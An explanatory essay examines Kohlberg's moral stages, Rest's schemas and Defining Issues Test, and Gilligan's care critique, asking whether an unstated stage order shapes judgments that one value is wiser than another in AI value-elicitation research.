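# Stage theories of moral maturity and the judgment that one value is wiser than another

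## Judging one value wiser than another, and what a stage theory claims

According to a stage theory of moral development, a person's moral thinking passes through qualitatively different forms in a fixed order. The best known is by the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who began it in his 1958 dissertation. Robert Kegan, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, later proposed a sequence that continues well into adult life. These theories matter for artificial intelligence because some methods for deciding how AI systems should behave involve asking people which of two values is wiser, and people may answer based on an idea of how people grow morally.

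A parent has a ten-year-old son who refuses to do his homework. The parent used to care most about instilling discipline, and so thought about routines, good examples and the satisfaction of sticking at something. Now the parent cares most about awakening the boy's curiosity and watches for moments when something interests him. The parent may have become wiser, if curiosity captures the purpose of the discipline, which was for the boy to achieve something and be glad of it. But the parent may also just have tired of the arguments, or made new friends who find talk of discipline harsh. The change would look the same from outside, and the meaning of "wiser" doesn't include a standard for telling these cases apart.

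The example adapts a comparison from Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, a study in which 500 Americans said what a chatbot should consider when it answers questions like this parent's. OpenAI supported the study through a program called Democratic Inputs to AI. Drawing out what people value so that developers can train or guide an AI system by it is called value elicitation. Developers want this because a system that only does what its user asks will help users who mean harm, and it can do damage even for users who don't. Klingefjord and colleagues give the case of a model that faithfully serves a political campaign and, under competitive pressure, produces persuasion so effective that it degrades public debate. The developers then need values from somewhere other than the user's instructions, and a company that writes them all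 itself will have trouble explaining why everyone else should accept them. Klingefjord and colleagues object to choosing the values by a vote or an average because people's values improve as they learn, so either method would select "the fat middle of wisdom" and lose what some people have already found out. Asking which value is wiser is meant to recover what those people have learned.

### What a stage theory claims

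Development doesn't always happen in stages. Someone who learns a few hundred new words a year is developing, but the learning never changes form. Kohlberg claimed that moral reasoning does develop in stages, following the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who had studied how children reason about rules and punishment. Kohlberg's six stages fall into three levels. Preconventional reasoning is about avoiding punishment and getting a good deal. Conventional reasoning is based first on what people close to one expect (Stage 3) and then on what keeps a society running (Stage 4). Postconventional reasoning (Stages 5 and 6) judges laws and customs by principles such as rights and justice. The theory's formal claims concern the shape of this development and could be true of stages with any content.

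One claim is that people move up through the stages in a fixed order without skipping any, so anyone who reasons at Stage 4 must once have reasoned at Stage 3. This is compatible with people moving at any speed and stopping at any stage, and most do stop before the last.

Each stage is also supposed to be a structured whole, a way of organizing reasons that a person applies across very different problems. On this view, a person's stage is separate from the verdict they reach. For example, *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001) uses reasons from Kohlberg's scoring manual about his most famous dilemma, in which a man named Heinz could steal a drug to save a life. Nine reasons support stealing the drug and nine oppose it, and each set runs from Stage 1 to Stage 5, including the in-between stages. Two people can therefore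 be at the same stage even if they disagree about the theft, or three stages apart even if they agree.

Sources disagree about how well real people fit this description. Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, a sympathetic handbook chapter, conclude from reviews of the research that the stages are integrated wholes and that people pass through them one at a time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development*, also fairly sympathetic to Kohlberg, reports the criticism that most subjects score at two adjacent stages, and sometimes at three, on a five-stage scale. A defender can reasonably say that some of these people are in transition, but if most people are in transition most of the time, calling the stages "wholes" means rather little.

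The stage-theory claim that matters most for comparing values is hierarchical integration, the idea that each stage keeps what the one before it could do and reorganizes it into something more adequate. Boom and colleagues quote the psychologist James Rest, who defines a new stage as a "transformation of elements of the old" together with new elements, rather than a replacement for the old stage or a layer on top of it. They also describe how a person might move from Stage 3 to Stage 4. A person at Stage 3 looks to the expectations of the immediate group, but then notices that everybody else is probably doing the same with a different group, and that loyalty to one's own group cannot settle what happens between groups. Stage 4 deals with this by taking a view of the whole social system, in which that loyalty remains as one consideration. A child who stops believing in ghosts also improves,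 but does so by dropping a belief rather than integrating it into a new view.

Finally, there should be no lasting regression to an earlier stage. An adult at Stage 4 can still haggle over a used car like someone at Stage 2, as long as they can still use Stage 4 reasoning when it is needed. Kohlberg found college students who seemed to slide back from Stage 4 into a relativism that resembled Stage 2, and he accounted for them by adding a transitional stage between Stages 4 and 5. He may have been right about those students, but redrawing the stages to fit awkward cases makes the claim of a fixed order harder to test.

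Few stage theories make all of these claims. Reams, in *A Brief History of Developmental Theory*, sorts the theories into hard models such as Kohlberg's, soft models such as Jane Loevinger's theory of ego development, and functional models such as Erik Erikson's account of the life cycle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the formal claims dispensable even for Kohlberg, because his data could show a direction of development without unified stages or an invariant sequence. This matters for the question about AI because a stage order, the ranking of ways of moral thinking from earlier to later, can persist without the theory that produced it. Somebody who has never heard of structured wholes may still feel that principles are more grown-up than loyalties, and refuting the formal claims would not remove that feeling.

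### Later, more complex, better

Placing one way of thinking at a higher stage than another seems to imply that it comes later in life, is more complex, and is better. These are separate claims that need different kinds of support.

Researchers can find the order in which moral views develop by interviewing the same people every few years. That order doesn't show that later views are better, since people also acquire cynicism and snobbery as they get older. iCog's *Arguments from developmental order*, an essay in cognitive science, explains how the same sequence can support opposite conclusions. One can argue that the earliest form of a mental capacity is the fundamental one because everything else grew out of it, or that the latest form is, because it is the mature one. Boom and colleagues similarly distinguish ordering in time from ordering "in an evaluative or logical sense", and they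 add that studies of the first are mostly irrelevant to the second.

Stage theorists define complexity by the structure of a person's thinking, which is more complex if it distinguishes and coordinates more considerations. A person at Stage 3 can consider their own view and another person's together, while a person at Stage 5 can also ask whether the institutions around them both deserve support. This complexity can be measured, at least roughly, and it seems to be an advantage. But complex reasoning can still be wrong. A tax adviser who has built an elaborate justification for cheating has coordinated many perspectives, including the inspector's, yet a child who says "but that's lying" has the better argument.

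Langbert (2010), in *Origins of Social Justice Education*, an opinion piece hostile to Kohlberg, accuses him of confusing complex thinking with moral maturity. That charge is too quick. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers in Kohlberg's tradition took care to show that the moral quality of the reasoning improves, not just the sophistication of the psychology behind it. So they recognized the difference and argued, roughly, that reasoning at each stage can solve moral problems that reasoning at the previous stage cannot. Whether that argument works is a separate question.

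Other theorists have been less careful. *Evaluative claims about foundational development* (1997), a chapter in a collection on the philosophy of development, is about how anyone could defend the claim that a stage is better than the one before it. Many developmental theories do not mention the question. Some theorists may not wish to make the claim, but more often, according to the chapter, they think it is obvious that development is improvement and so see no need to argue for it.

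Moral evaluation may enter a stage theory before there are any data. *The development of justice conceptions and the unavoidability of the normative* argues this about William Damon's stage theory of how children come to think about justice. A researcher in this field has to decide what counts as a conception of justice and which conceptions are better or worse, and both decisions are partly moral. Damon assumed that every choice about how to distribute things is a choice about justice, which the article disputes. If a girl gives her best friend the larger piece of cake, Damon's assumption implies that she has a view about fair shares, perhaps an immature one. But she may have no such view and simply be fond of her friend. If a researcher scores enough answers on Damon's assumption, the data will show children "progressing" away from affection, partly because of the scoring.

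The parent's case can be divided in the same way. Curiosity came later by stipulation, but it isn't obviously more complex. In the study by Klingefjord and colleagues, the card for the discipline value lists four things to pay attention to, and the card for curiosity lists three. Counting items is a crude measure of complexity, but it doesn't depend on a moral judgment. If curiosity is better, it must be for some reason other than its order or complexity.

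### How a stage order could enter a "wiser" judgment

A hidden criterion is a standard that decides a comparison even though the people making it have not stated or agreed to that standard. Suppose the judges at an essay contest are told to reward originality but reliably pick the longer essay. Length is their hidden criterion, though they sincerely believe they are rewarding originality. Whether a standard is hidden does not determine whether it is a bad one. A correlation between length and winning is not enough to show that length is the criterion, because original essays may happen to run long. One would have to compare equally original essays of different lengths.

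Judgments that one value is wiser than another may depend on an order of moral stages. That order could enter through the definition of "wiser", the questions and texts that participants see, or the participants' own sense of maturity.

In the study by Klingefjord and colleagues, a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, having learned to choose by the first, the person no longer needs the second there. This may be, for instance, because the first made clear what was really important about the second or balanced it with other important values. This resembles Rest's definition of hierarchical integration, since in both the new way of thinking keeps what was worth keeping in the old one. But Klingefjord and colleagues' definition compares only two values at a time, in one context, and does not rank rights above loyalty or autonomy above obedience. It shares the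 form of a stage theory, and may have borrowed it, but does not specify an order, which would have to come from something else.

The study's questions and texts could have influenced which values participants judged wiser. Participants voted on short stories, written by the language model GPT-4, about a person who moves from one value to another. If GPT-4 picked up from its training text the idea that people grow out of rules and into self-expression, its stories about that change may be more convincing than its stories about the reverse. Klingefjord and colleagues list this kind of model bias among the limitations of their method and say that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway participants.

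The order may also come from the participants. Boom and colleagues asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort moral statements on a scale from "simplistic" to "wise", whether or not they agreed with the action. This is close to what participants do in value elicitation, and it presupposes that people already have some such scale in mind. If they do, and it matches Kohlberg's, it is less clear that anything has gone wrong, since the aim is to learn what people value, including their views about maturity. It would be a problem if participants thought they were judging the two values in front of them but were applying a general ranking that they might reject if they saw it written out. It would also matter whose ranking it was, since a sample from one country may share a picture of maturity that people elsewhere do not.

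Kohlberg held that each later stage is more adequate than the one before. The psychologist Carol Gilligan replied that his order undervalues the moral thinking of many women because it favours a justice orientation, which starts from rights, fairness and impartial rules, over a care orientation, which starts from relationships, needs and responsibility for particular people. Critics such as the anthropologist Richard Shweder hold that Kohlberg's order presents one culture's ideals as moral maturity for all cultures. Kegan holds that adults can move from a socialized mind, guided by the expectations of others, to a self-authoring mind, guided by a value system they have made their own. Rest and the other "neo-Kohlbergians" keep the idea that moral thinking advances but give up the strict stages. Klingefjord and colleagues hold that people can recognize one value as wiser than another without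 any final standard or universal rule behind the judgment. The opposing view is that such judgments still follow an unwritten stage order, so the objections to Kohlberg apply to them as well.

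## Kohlberg's case that later moral stages are more adequate

Kohlberg had a political reason for ranking forms of moral thinking. According to the psychologist Lapsley, he saw his theory as a response to the Holocaust and to social sciences that offered no way to argue against an ideology of genocide. If moral views differ only as customs do, one can say that Nazi officials broke other people's customs but not that they reasoned badly. Kohlberg wanted grounds for saying that they did, and he looked for them in how children's moral thinking develops.

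### The Heinz dilemma and the six stages

Kohlberg's interviewers told people a story and asked what the main character should do. In the best-known story, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her. He paid $200 for the radium in it and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about half the price. The druggist won't sell it for less or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. In *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, Crain (1985) gives an answer for each stage to the question of whether Heinz should have done that.

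At Stage 1, right and wrong depend on what powerful people permit and punish. A child typically says Heinz was wrong because people who steal get punished.

At Stage 2, the child recognizes that people want different things and treats morality as a matter of interests and fair deals. One boy thought Heinz could steal if he wanted to keep his wife alive, but had no need to if he would rather marry someone younger. The child still considers punishment, but only as a risk to weigh, no longer as proof that the act was wrong.

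At Stage 3, a good person has good motives and lives up to what others expect. Don, aged 13, blamed the druggist for being unfair, pointed out that Heinz loved his wife, and thought anyone would have done the same.

A person at Stage 4 asks what would happen to society if everyone acted like Heinz. One respondent worried about sounding like a law-and-order politician, but thought there would be chaos if everyone decided for themselves what was right and wrong.

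A person at Stage 5 asks which rights any society ought to protect, and sees laws as an agreement that people can change democratically. One young man said that Heinz should save his wife because life matters more than property, and that Heinz should do the same for a stranger. He thought the judge should still punish Heinz, but lightly.

A person at Stage 6 looks for principles of justice that everyone could accept. They would imagine being the druggist, Heinz and the wife in turn, and choose a solution without knowing which of the three they would be. Crain works out this answer himself rather than quoting anyone. Kohlberg had trouble finding people who consistently reasoned this way.

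Kohlberg's scorers classified answers by the reasons given, regardless of the verdict. A child at Stage 1 can approve of the theft, for instance because Heinz asked first and didn't take anything big, so he won't be punished. A McGill University educational website about the brain gives opposite answers from two adults at Stage 4. One thinks Heinz had to let his wife die because stealing is illegal, and the other thinks he had to steal because the law punishes people who fail to help someone in danger. But a child who was simply afraid of prison could also talk about legal penalties, so the interviewer has to find out what the law means to the speaker. Talk of rights is just as ambiguous. Someone who believes in a right to life because the Bible grants it is still at Stage 4, according to Crain, and would presumably put property first if the Bible did.

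Interviewers therefore asked follow-up questions. A teaching handout from Centropa, a Jewish history organization, lists several. Does it matter whether Heinz loves his wife? Should he steal for a stranger, or for a pet he loves? Does being illegal make stealing morally wrong? A person who says Heinz should steal for a wife he loves but not for a stranger is probably reasoning from affection, which suggests Stage 3. When Kohlberg had other judges score a sample of the answers independently, they largely agreed with one another.

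### Following the same boys for twenty years

Kohlberg began with boys aged 10, 13 and 16 from middle- and lower-class families in Chicago. Crain reports 72 boys, while Snarey and Samuelson report 84. Older boys tended to score higher. This fits a fixed order of stages but can't establish one, because a 13-year-old who scores at Stage 3 may never have been at Stage 2. To find out, researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly as they grow up.

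The first two studies to test the theory retested teenagers at three-year intervals. Most stayed at the same stage or moved up by one, but some seemed to skip a stage and others fell back, which counted against the theory. Kohlberg decided that his scoring manual was at fault because it relied too much on what people said and too little on how they reasoned. He and his colleagues wrote a new one that made the higher stages harder to reach.

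Kohlberg, Anne Colby and two colleagues then published *A longitudinal study of moral judgment* (1983), on 58 boys whom they had followed for 20 years and interviewed every three or four years. They developed the new manual on seven of the boys and tested it on the other 51. Crain reports that none of the 51 skipped a stage and that three (about 6 percent) showed signs of going backwards. Across nine dilemmas, people reasoned at their main stage about two-thirds of the time. Stage 4 became the most common only when the participants were in their twenties and thirties. Stage 5 first appeared in the mid-twenties and stayed rare.

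Kohlberg's team was right to test the manual on boys whose answers they hadn't used to write it. Still, they had changed their measure after it gave unwelcome results. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, object that researchers should judge a scoring system by several standards, and not only by how neatly people climb the stages. Four other longitudinal studies of the time gave similar results to Kohlberg's, though two of them found regression in up to 15 percent of people. The evidence for the order is therefore fairly good as far as Stage 4, at least for American boys. (The lack of girls and of other countries in this sample helped to prompt two well-known objections, from Gilligan and from critics of cultural bias.)

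There is much less evidence for the highest stages than for the earlier ones. Interviewers have rarely found Stages 5 and 6 in any country, and Rest and colleagues call this an especially serious problem because Kohlberg defined the whole sequence from the viewpoint of those two stages. If hardly anyone reaches them, the claim that they are the most adequate has to depend mostly on philosophical argument.

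### The argument that later means better

Kohlberg published that argument in his 1971 paper *From Is to Ought*, whose playful subtitle is about getting away with the "naturalistic fallacy". He used this term to mean inferring what ought to be directly from what is. He claimed that a correct explanation of why people move up the stages would also be, broadly, a correct argument for moving up.

Kohlberg thought that moral development is like correcting a mistake in a sum. If a student changes her answer because she has spotted a mistake, the explanation of her new answer also justifies it, which it wouldn't if she had copied the answer from her neighbour. In his view, people move to a later stage because they run into problems that their current way of thinking can't handle, not because their genes set the schedule or because adults teach them each new stage. Crain imagines a young man who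 thinks everyone should obey a new law because laws hold society together. When a woman reminds him that Nazi Germany was well organized too, he has a reason to doubt that order is enough, and may move a little towards Stage 5.

Moshe Blatt, a student of Kohlberg's, tested whether argument can produce this kind of movement. He held 12 weekly discussions of moral dilemmas with sixth graders and encouraged arguments one stage above those of most of the class. More than half of the children moved up a full stage. Later attempts to repeat the result usually produced changes of a third of a stage or less, though these were still larger than in comparison groups. The experiments support Kohlberg's account only in part, because the children may also have deferred to the adult. One discussion was about a man who takes a stranger's car by force to get his injured son to hospital. A boy felt that the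 stranger had been wrong to refuse the car but couldn't explain why, and Blatt eventually told the class that the refusal was wrong according to God's laws. Crain regrets this, since the boy might have worked out an answer for himself.

Even if people do move up for reasons, Kohlberg still had to explain what makes the later reasoning better. He used two standards from general theories of mental development. Differentiation means separating considerations that a person used to treat as one, and integration means bringing them under a single way of deciding. His example of differentiation is the value of life. At the earlier stages, a person values the life of Heinz's wife because an authority says so, because she is useful, because Heinz loves her, or because society depends on respect for life. At Stage 5, a person values her life apart from all of these reasons, and can therefore explain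 why Heinz should help even an unloved stranger. Following Piaget, Kohlberg held that more differentiated and integrated thinking is in better equilibrium, meaning roughly that new problems are less likely to create conflicts within it.

The upper stages are meant to show the same progress. A person at Stage 4 wants society to run smoothly. But a dictatorship can run smoothly, so a person at Stage 5 also asks about rights and democratic procedures. A majority can follow those procedures and still vote for a law that harms a minority. Kohlberg introduced Stage 6 to deal with cases in which a fair procedure leads to an unjust result.

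Kohlberg defended Stage 6 at length in 1973 in *The Claim to Moral Adequacy of a Highest Stage of Moral Judgment*, where his main idea is reversibility. A judgment is reversible if the person who makes it would still accept it after changing places with anyone else in the situation. He later called the test for this "moral musical chairs". The person judging takes the position of everyone involved and considers what each could claim. They then ask whether each claimant would keep the claim without knowing whose position they would end up in, and act on the claims that the claimants would keep.

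In the Heinz case, the druggist claims a right to his property. If he didn't know whether he would be the druggist or Heinz's dying wife, he would drop that claim, because losing a dose of the drug is much less bad than dying. The wife, however, could keep her claim to life without knowing which of them she would be. So the drug should go to her, even if Heinz has to steal it. This reasoning closely follows the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that fair principles are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society.

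Kohlberg's separation of reasons from verdicts does not hold at Stage 6. Two people at Stage 4 can disagree about the theft, but two people at Stage 6 are supposed to reach the same answer, so anyone who changes places and still sides with the druggist must have made a mistake. This makes the theory, as Rest and colleagues put it, both a psychological account of change over time and a theory of ethics. The ethical theory needs a premise that changing places doesn't supply. Crain notes that the solution works only if everyone receives full and equal respect, since people who thought the wife mattered less than the druggist could change places without agreeing to save her. The procedure also doesn't settle who counts as a party, which is partly why the question about the pet is hard.

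### What philosophers objected to, and how Kohlberg replied

Kohlberg and Power (1981), in *Moral Development, Religious Thinking, and the Question of a Seventh Stage*, accuse people who base morality on divine command of committing the naturalistic fallacy. They argue that something isn't right just because God commands it, any more than it is right just because a majority in a Gallup poll supports it. One can likewise ask of Kohlberg's own theory why a way of reasoning should be right just because it develops last.

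Kohlberg answered that coming later doesn't by itself make a stage right. Kohlberg and Power write that researchers must work out philosophically what moral development is before they study it, and that their findings can then confirm, revise or enrich that philosophical starting point. So critics are unfair to Kohlberg when they accuse him of simply inferring what is moral from the ages at which children reach each stage. But his reply makes the argument depend more on its philosophical starting point, which the American philosopher William Alston had already attacked.

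In his 1971 paper, Kohlberg argued that later stages come closer to distinctively moral reasoning, as philosophers such as R. M. Hare defined it. On this definition, moral judgments tell people what to do and apply to everyone in the same situation. In comments published in the same volume, Alston objected that philosophers have defended several other definitions of morality and that Kohlberg hadn't given good grounds for choosing this one. For example, some philosophers define morality by its subject, such as human welfare, and by that standard a boy who worries about the dying wife is already making a fully moral judgment. Even if Hare's definition is correct, reasoning that is more distinctively moral need not be morally better, just as a poem that follows the rules of the sonnet more strictly need not be a better poem.

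Kohlberg gave ground on both points in *Moral Stages: A Current Formulation and a Response to Critics* (1983), written with Charles Levine and Alexandra Hewer. They listed their philosophical commitments as assumptions that guided the research. They also stopped claiming that the explanation of why people move to later stages and the justification for calling those stages better are broadly the same theory, and said instead that the two complement each other. If many adults reached Stage 5, thought it over and went back to Stage 3, that would be a reason to doubt that Stage 5 is more adequate. If they don't go back, the moral theory has passed a test but hasn't been proved. This seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than the one Kohlberg made in 1971. Someone who rejects his assumptions about morality can now accept all his data and still deny that Stage 5 is better than Stage 4.

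The philosopher Owen Flanagan, who debated Kohlberg in the journal *Ethics* in 1982 and returned to the subject in *Varieties of Moral Personality* (1991), doubted that any single sequence could measure moral maturity. People can be good in different ways, and moral life includes friendship, kindness and raising children as well as conflicts of rights. Reversibility is a test for settling disputes between people, and it is little help to someone deciding what to care about. The parent who has to choose between discipline and curiosity, for example, can take the boy's place and still find either value acceptable, because parent and son are not making competing claims.

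Kohlberg replied by limiting the theory's scope. In the 1980s he described his stages as stages of justice reasoning and accepted that explaining the rest of morality would take other ideas. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, think this answers the complaint, because a theory can't be faulted much for leaving out what its author never claimed to cover. That is fair to Kohlberg, but it means that a ranking of justice reasoning can't serve as a ranking of moral wisdom in general. People who use it to compare two values for a parent are applying it to a question that the later Kohlberg didn't claim to answer.

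Rest and colleagues also doubt whether good moral thinking depends on a highest principle. They cite the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who served with ten others on a US commission on the use of human subjects in research. The commissioners could agree on particular cases, but not on the abstract principles that justified their judgments. Toulmin concluded that people build up morality as judges build up common law, by comparing new cases with settled ones. A defender of Kohlberg could answer that the commissioners were all putting themselves in the research subjects' place, whatever principles they professed. That is possible, but the defender would need evidence, and interviews about principles would be a poor way to get it if the commissioners couldn't state the principle they were using.

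According to Crain, Kohlberg and his colleagues also weren't finding people who consistently reasoned at Stage 6, and Kohlberg came to think that his dilemmas couldn't separate it from Stage 5. He removed Stage 6 from the scoring manual, called it a "theoretical stage" and had scorers count all postconventional answers as Stage 5. This is hard to reconcile with Kohlberg and Power's view that the principles of Stage 6 are the universal outgrowth of human nature. They could reply that an outgrowth may be universal in principle and still rare because most people never get the right conditions. But without people who have reached Stage 6, nobody can observe that they stay there, or that they got there because Stage 5 had failed them. Sonnert and Commons (1994) propose in *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development* that Stage 6 exists only between people and is not a property of any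 individual. That might explain why interviews with individuals failed to find it, but it also means that Stage 6 is no longer something a person grows into.

### Schemas in place of stages

James Rest and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota accepted many of these criticisms but kept Kohlberg's view that moral thinking advances from conventional to postconventional, and that this advance is a moral improvement. They gave up the picture of development as a staircase. They think that people use several ways of thinking at once, and that development changes how often they use each. An adult may think mostly about rules, sometimes about rights and occasionally about personal advantage.

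They call these ways of thinking schemas. A schema is general knowledge that a person has built up from experience and uses to interpret new situations. Someone with a schema for restaurants expects a menu and a bill without having to work out why. Rest and colleagues describe three moral schemas:

- The personal interest schema looks at what each person in the story stands to gain or lose, including the people they love. It combines Stages 2 and 3.
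- The maintaining norms schema looks at the rules, roles and authorities that allow strangers to cooperate. It comes from Stage 4.
- The postconventional schema looks at ideals that people can share and criticize, and judges the rules by them. It comes from Stages 5 and 6.

Rest and colleagues combine Stages 2 and 3 because answers from the two stages group together statistically among people old enough to take their test. Heinz's love for his wife and his fear of prison therefore count as the same kind of consideration, which bears on Gilligan's complaint that theories in this tradition undervalue care. But Rest and colleagues apply their schemas only to "macromorality", the question of how a whole society should organize cooperation, and they accept that loyalty and partiality are praiseworthy in face-to-face relationships.

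They also define postconventional thinking without relying on Rawls. Someone thinks postconventionally if they base moral obligations on ideals that others can share, that treat everyone reciprocally and that remain open to scrutiny. Rawls qualifies, and so do his libertarian and communitarian critics. A few positions don't, such as Nietzsche's and religious views on which God's will is beyond human questioning. This definition is better than Stage 6 because it is much less partisan. But Alston's objection still partly applies, because a believer who thinks that some commands are not open to human scrutiny will not accept openness to scrutiny as a neutral measure of moral progress.

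### The Defining Issues Test and the P-score

Rest also replaced the interview with the Defining Issues Test (DIT), a questionnaire he developed in the 1970s in which people judge reasons that the researchers have written for them. He and his colleagues think that people often can't explain how they reach a judgment, and that interviewers credit them only with what they can put into words. Recognizing a reason may be easier than producing one, just as picking one's old telephone number from a list is easier than recalling it. They also suspect that interviewers tend to hear their own theories in people's answers, and observe that the people Kohlberg interviewed sounded like Rawls, while those Gilligan interviewed sounded like feminists. Kohlberg was not convinced and compared the DIT to alchemy.

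A person taking the original DIT reads six dilemmas, including Heinz's. For each one, they say what the character should do, or that they can't decide. They then rate the importance of 12 short statements, mostly phrased as questions, and rank the four most important. One statement for Heinz is about whether a community's laws will be upheld (Stage 4), and another is about whether it isn't natural for a loving husband to steal (Stage 3). The statements are deliberately fragmentary, so that people have to fill in the argument from the schemas they already have. Participants in the study by Klingefjord and colleagues also judged considerations rather than final answers, comparing values written as lists of things to pay attention to.

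The P-score is the share of weight that a person gives to postconventional considerations. In each dilemma the statement ranked first earns 40 points, the second 30, the third 20 and the fourth 10. The points for statements from Stages 5 and 6 make up the P-score for that dilemma, and the average over all the dilemmas is the person's overall score. Suppose someone's four top-ranked statements about Heinz come from Stages 5, 4, 6 and 3, in that order:

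| Rank | Stage of the statement | Schema | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | Postconventional | 40 |
| Second | 4 | Maintaining norms | 30 |
| Third | 6 | Postconventional | 20 |
| Fourth | 3 | Personal interest | 10 |

The P-score is 40 + 20 = 60, with 30 points for maintaining norms and 10 for personal interest. If the person had ranked the same statements in the opposite order, the P-score would have been 40. A score of 60 doesn't mean that the person is "at Stage 5". The score also doesn't show how the other 40 points divide, so a person who gives them all to maintaining norms gets the same P-score as one who gives them all to personal interest. Rest and colleagues later preferred an index called N2, which also uses the ratings, but it too can give the same score to people with different mixtures.

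The DIT does well by the usual standards for psychological tests, with reliability in the high .70s to low .80s, where 1 is perfect consistency. Rest and colleagues report that education accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation in scores in large mixed samples. In a review of a dozen studies with 755 students, scores rose by 0.80 standard deviations between the first and last years of college, which is a large change. Courses built around discussing dilemmas raised scores by 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 in comparison groups. These results make it hard to dismiss the P-score as noise, but they don't show why education raises it. Scores would rise whether students were learning to see problems they used to miss or learning which considerations educated people take seriously.

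Another result bears on Kohlberg's idea that later stages are in better equilibrium. Rest and colleagues compared how easily people with one dominant schema and people who mix all three handled the dilemmas. They report that, as they expected, people with a dominant schema answered "can't decide" less often and were more consistent from one task to the next, whichever schema was dominant. In this respect, somebody who thinks firmly in terms of rules and authority is as settled as somebody who thinks firmly in terms of shared ideals. Kohlberg meant more by equilibrium than ease and consistency, so the finding doesn't refute him, but it does mean that feeling one's view is stable and coherent is no sign of having reached a later stage.

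## Gilligan's care ethics and the evidence on sex differences

Kohlberg developed his stages by interviewing boys. Carol Gilligan, who worked with him at Harvard, came to think that this had distorted the stages. According to *An Ethic of Care* (Larrabee, 1993), a collection of papers on the dispute that followed, Gilligan wanted to study people facing a real moral decision and had planned to interview Harvard students facing the Vietnam draft. The draft ended, the US Supreme Court legalized abortion in 1973, and she interviewed pregnant women instead. She published her argument in a 1977 article and a 1982 book, *In a Different Voice*. In an interview many years later, *Revisiting “In a Different Voice”*, Gilligan (2018) recalled noticing that psychologists studied men and then generalized to human beings.

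Her argument contains three claims that are easy to run together:

- Women score lower than men on Kohlberg's scale.
- Women reason differently from men, more often from a care orientation than from a justice orientation.
- The scale mistakes a different moral outlook for an immature one.

Scorers could be mistaking care reasoning for immaturity even if women and men score the same. Suppose a school gives bilingual pupils a writing test and takes off marks for every sentence in Spanish. If all the pupils write in English, girls and boys may do equally well, but the marking scheme still treats good Spanish as bad English. One would find this out by looking at how the examiners mark a Spanish sentence, not by comparing the girls' marks with the boys'.

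### How a caring answer scores Stage 3

In Gilligan's best-known example, from the 1982 book, two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy, answer the Heinz dilemma. Jake thinks Heinz should steal the drug, because a life is worth more than money. He compares the dilemma to a maths problem with people in it. Amy doesn't think Heinz should steal, but she doesn't think his wife should die either. She reasons that if Heinz went to prison, his wife might fall ill again and have nobody to get her more of the drug, so they should talk it over and find some other way to pay.

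Amy scores about a full stage below Jake on Kohlberg's scale. He has ranked life above property, which is what the dilemma is meant to test, while she seems to dodge the question. Gilligan thinks Amy has understood the problem differently. Amy sees a druggist who isn't responding to someone who needs him, so she looks for a way to make him respond. A scorer could fairly object that the druggist has already refused, and that Amy has changed the problem rather than solved it. But changing the problem is often sensible outside an interview, and Kohlberg's scorers had no way to give her credit for it.

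*In a Different Voice* (Gilligan, 1985), a reprint of the 1977 article, traces such scores to Kohlberg's definition of Stage 3, in which good behaviour is whatever pleases or helps other people and wins their approval. This definition groups the desire for approval with the desire to help. A teenager might lend money so that his friends will like him, while a nurse might sit up with an unconscious patient who will never know about it. If both explain that one should be there for people, both sound like Stage 3. However well the nurse reasons about keeping relationships intact, she can score higher only if she derives her concern from something else, such as a social duty (Stage 4) or the patient's rights (Stage 5).

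Gilligan found adults whose moral thinking seemed more mature than their answers to Kohlberg's dilemmas suggested. One woman in her late twenties wondered whether it was right to buy shoes when she already had a pair and other people had none. She felt driven to take care of her mother, of other people's children and of the world. Gilligan thought this was clearly postconventional, since the woman had gone far beyond what anyone expected of her. But her answers to the dilemmas didn't qualify as principled. Kohlberg explained such mismatches as signs of a transition between conventional and principled thinking. One of his examples of Stage 5 was a man of 25 who thought morality meant recognizing people's rights and not interfering with them. It is hard to see why his answer is more mature than the woman's, unless one already thinks that morality is mainly about rights.

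Gilligan interviewed Jake and Amy again at fifteen, and by then both used both outlooks. In her reply to critics, which Larrabee reprints, she reports that Amy rose a full stage once she could solve the dilemma in terms of justice. Jake's score didn't change, although he had learned to see the dilemma as a story about two people whose situations one would have to understand. Two children can't establish a general pattern, but this is the right kind of evidence for the claim that the scale mismeasures care, because it shows how much each kind of learning raises a child's score.

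### The abortion interviews and Gilligan's own levels

Counselling services referred 29 women of various ages, races and social classes to Gilligan for the abortion study, and most took part while they were still deciding. Twenty-one chose abortion, four decided to have the baby, three remained in doubt and one miscarried. Gilligan asked each woman what she was considering, who else was involved and how the decision affected her view of herself, and then gave her three of Kohlberg's dilemmas. The women repeatedly used the words "selfish" and "responsible". From their answers, Gilligan described three levels of moral thinking about care.

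At the first level, a woman is concerned with her own survival. One 18-year-old didn't want a baby because she wanted to go to school, and saw no further question about what was right. A woman begins to leave this level when she criticizes her wishes as selfish. One 17-year-old had liked the idea of a baby because she was lonely, but then thought about how much responsibility a child would be.

At the second level, being good means caring for others at one's own expense. One 25-year-old woman had an abortion she didn't want, for the sake of her lover and his wife and children. Afterwards she blamed him, which harmed the relationship she had been trying to protect. Women begin to leave this level when they ask whether they may count their own needs too, and whether they have been honest about what they want.

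At the third level, care includes both oneself and others, under a general principle of not hurting people. Another woman of 25, who was considering her second abortion, decided that she had a responsibility to herself as well, and that it would be wrong to have a child to pay off "imaginary debts to the world". She thought that every option, including abortion, would hurt someone and that she had to answer for the one she chose.

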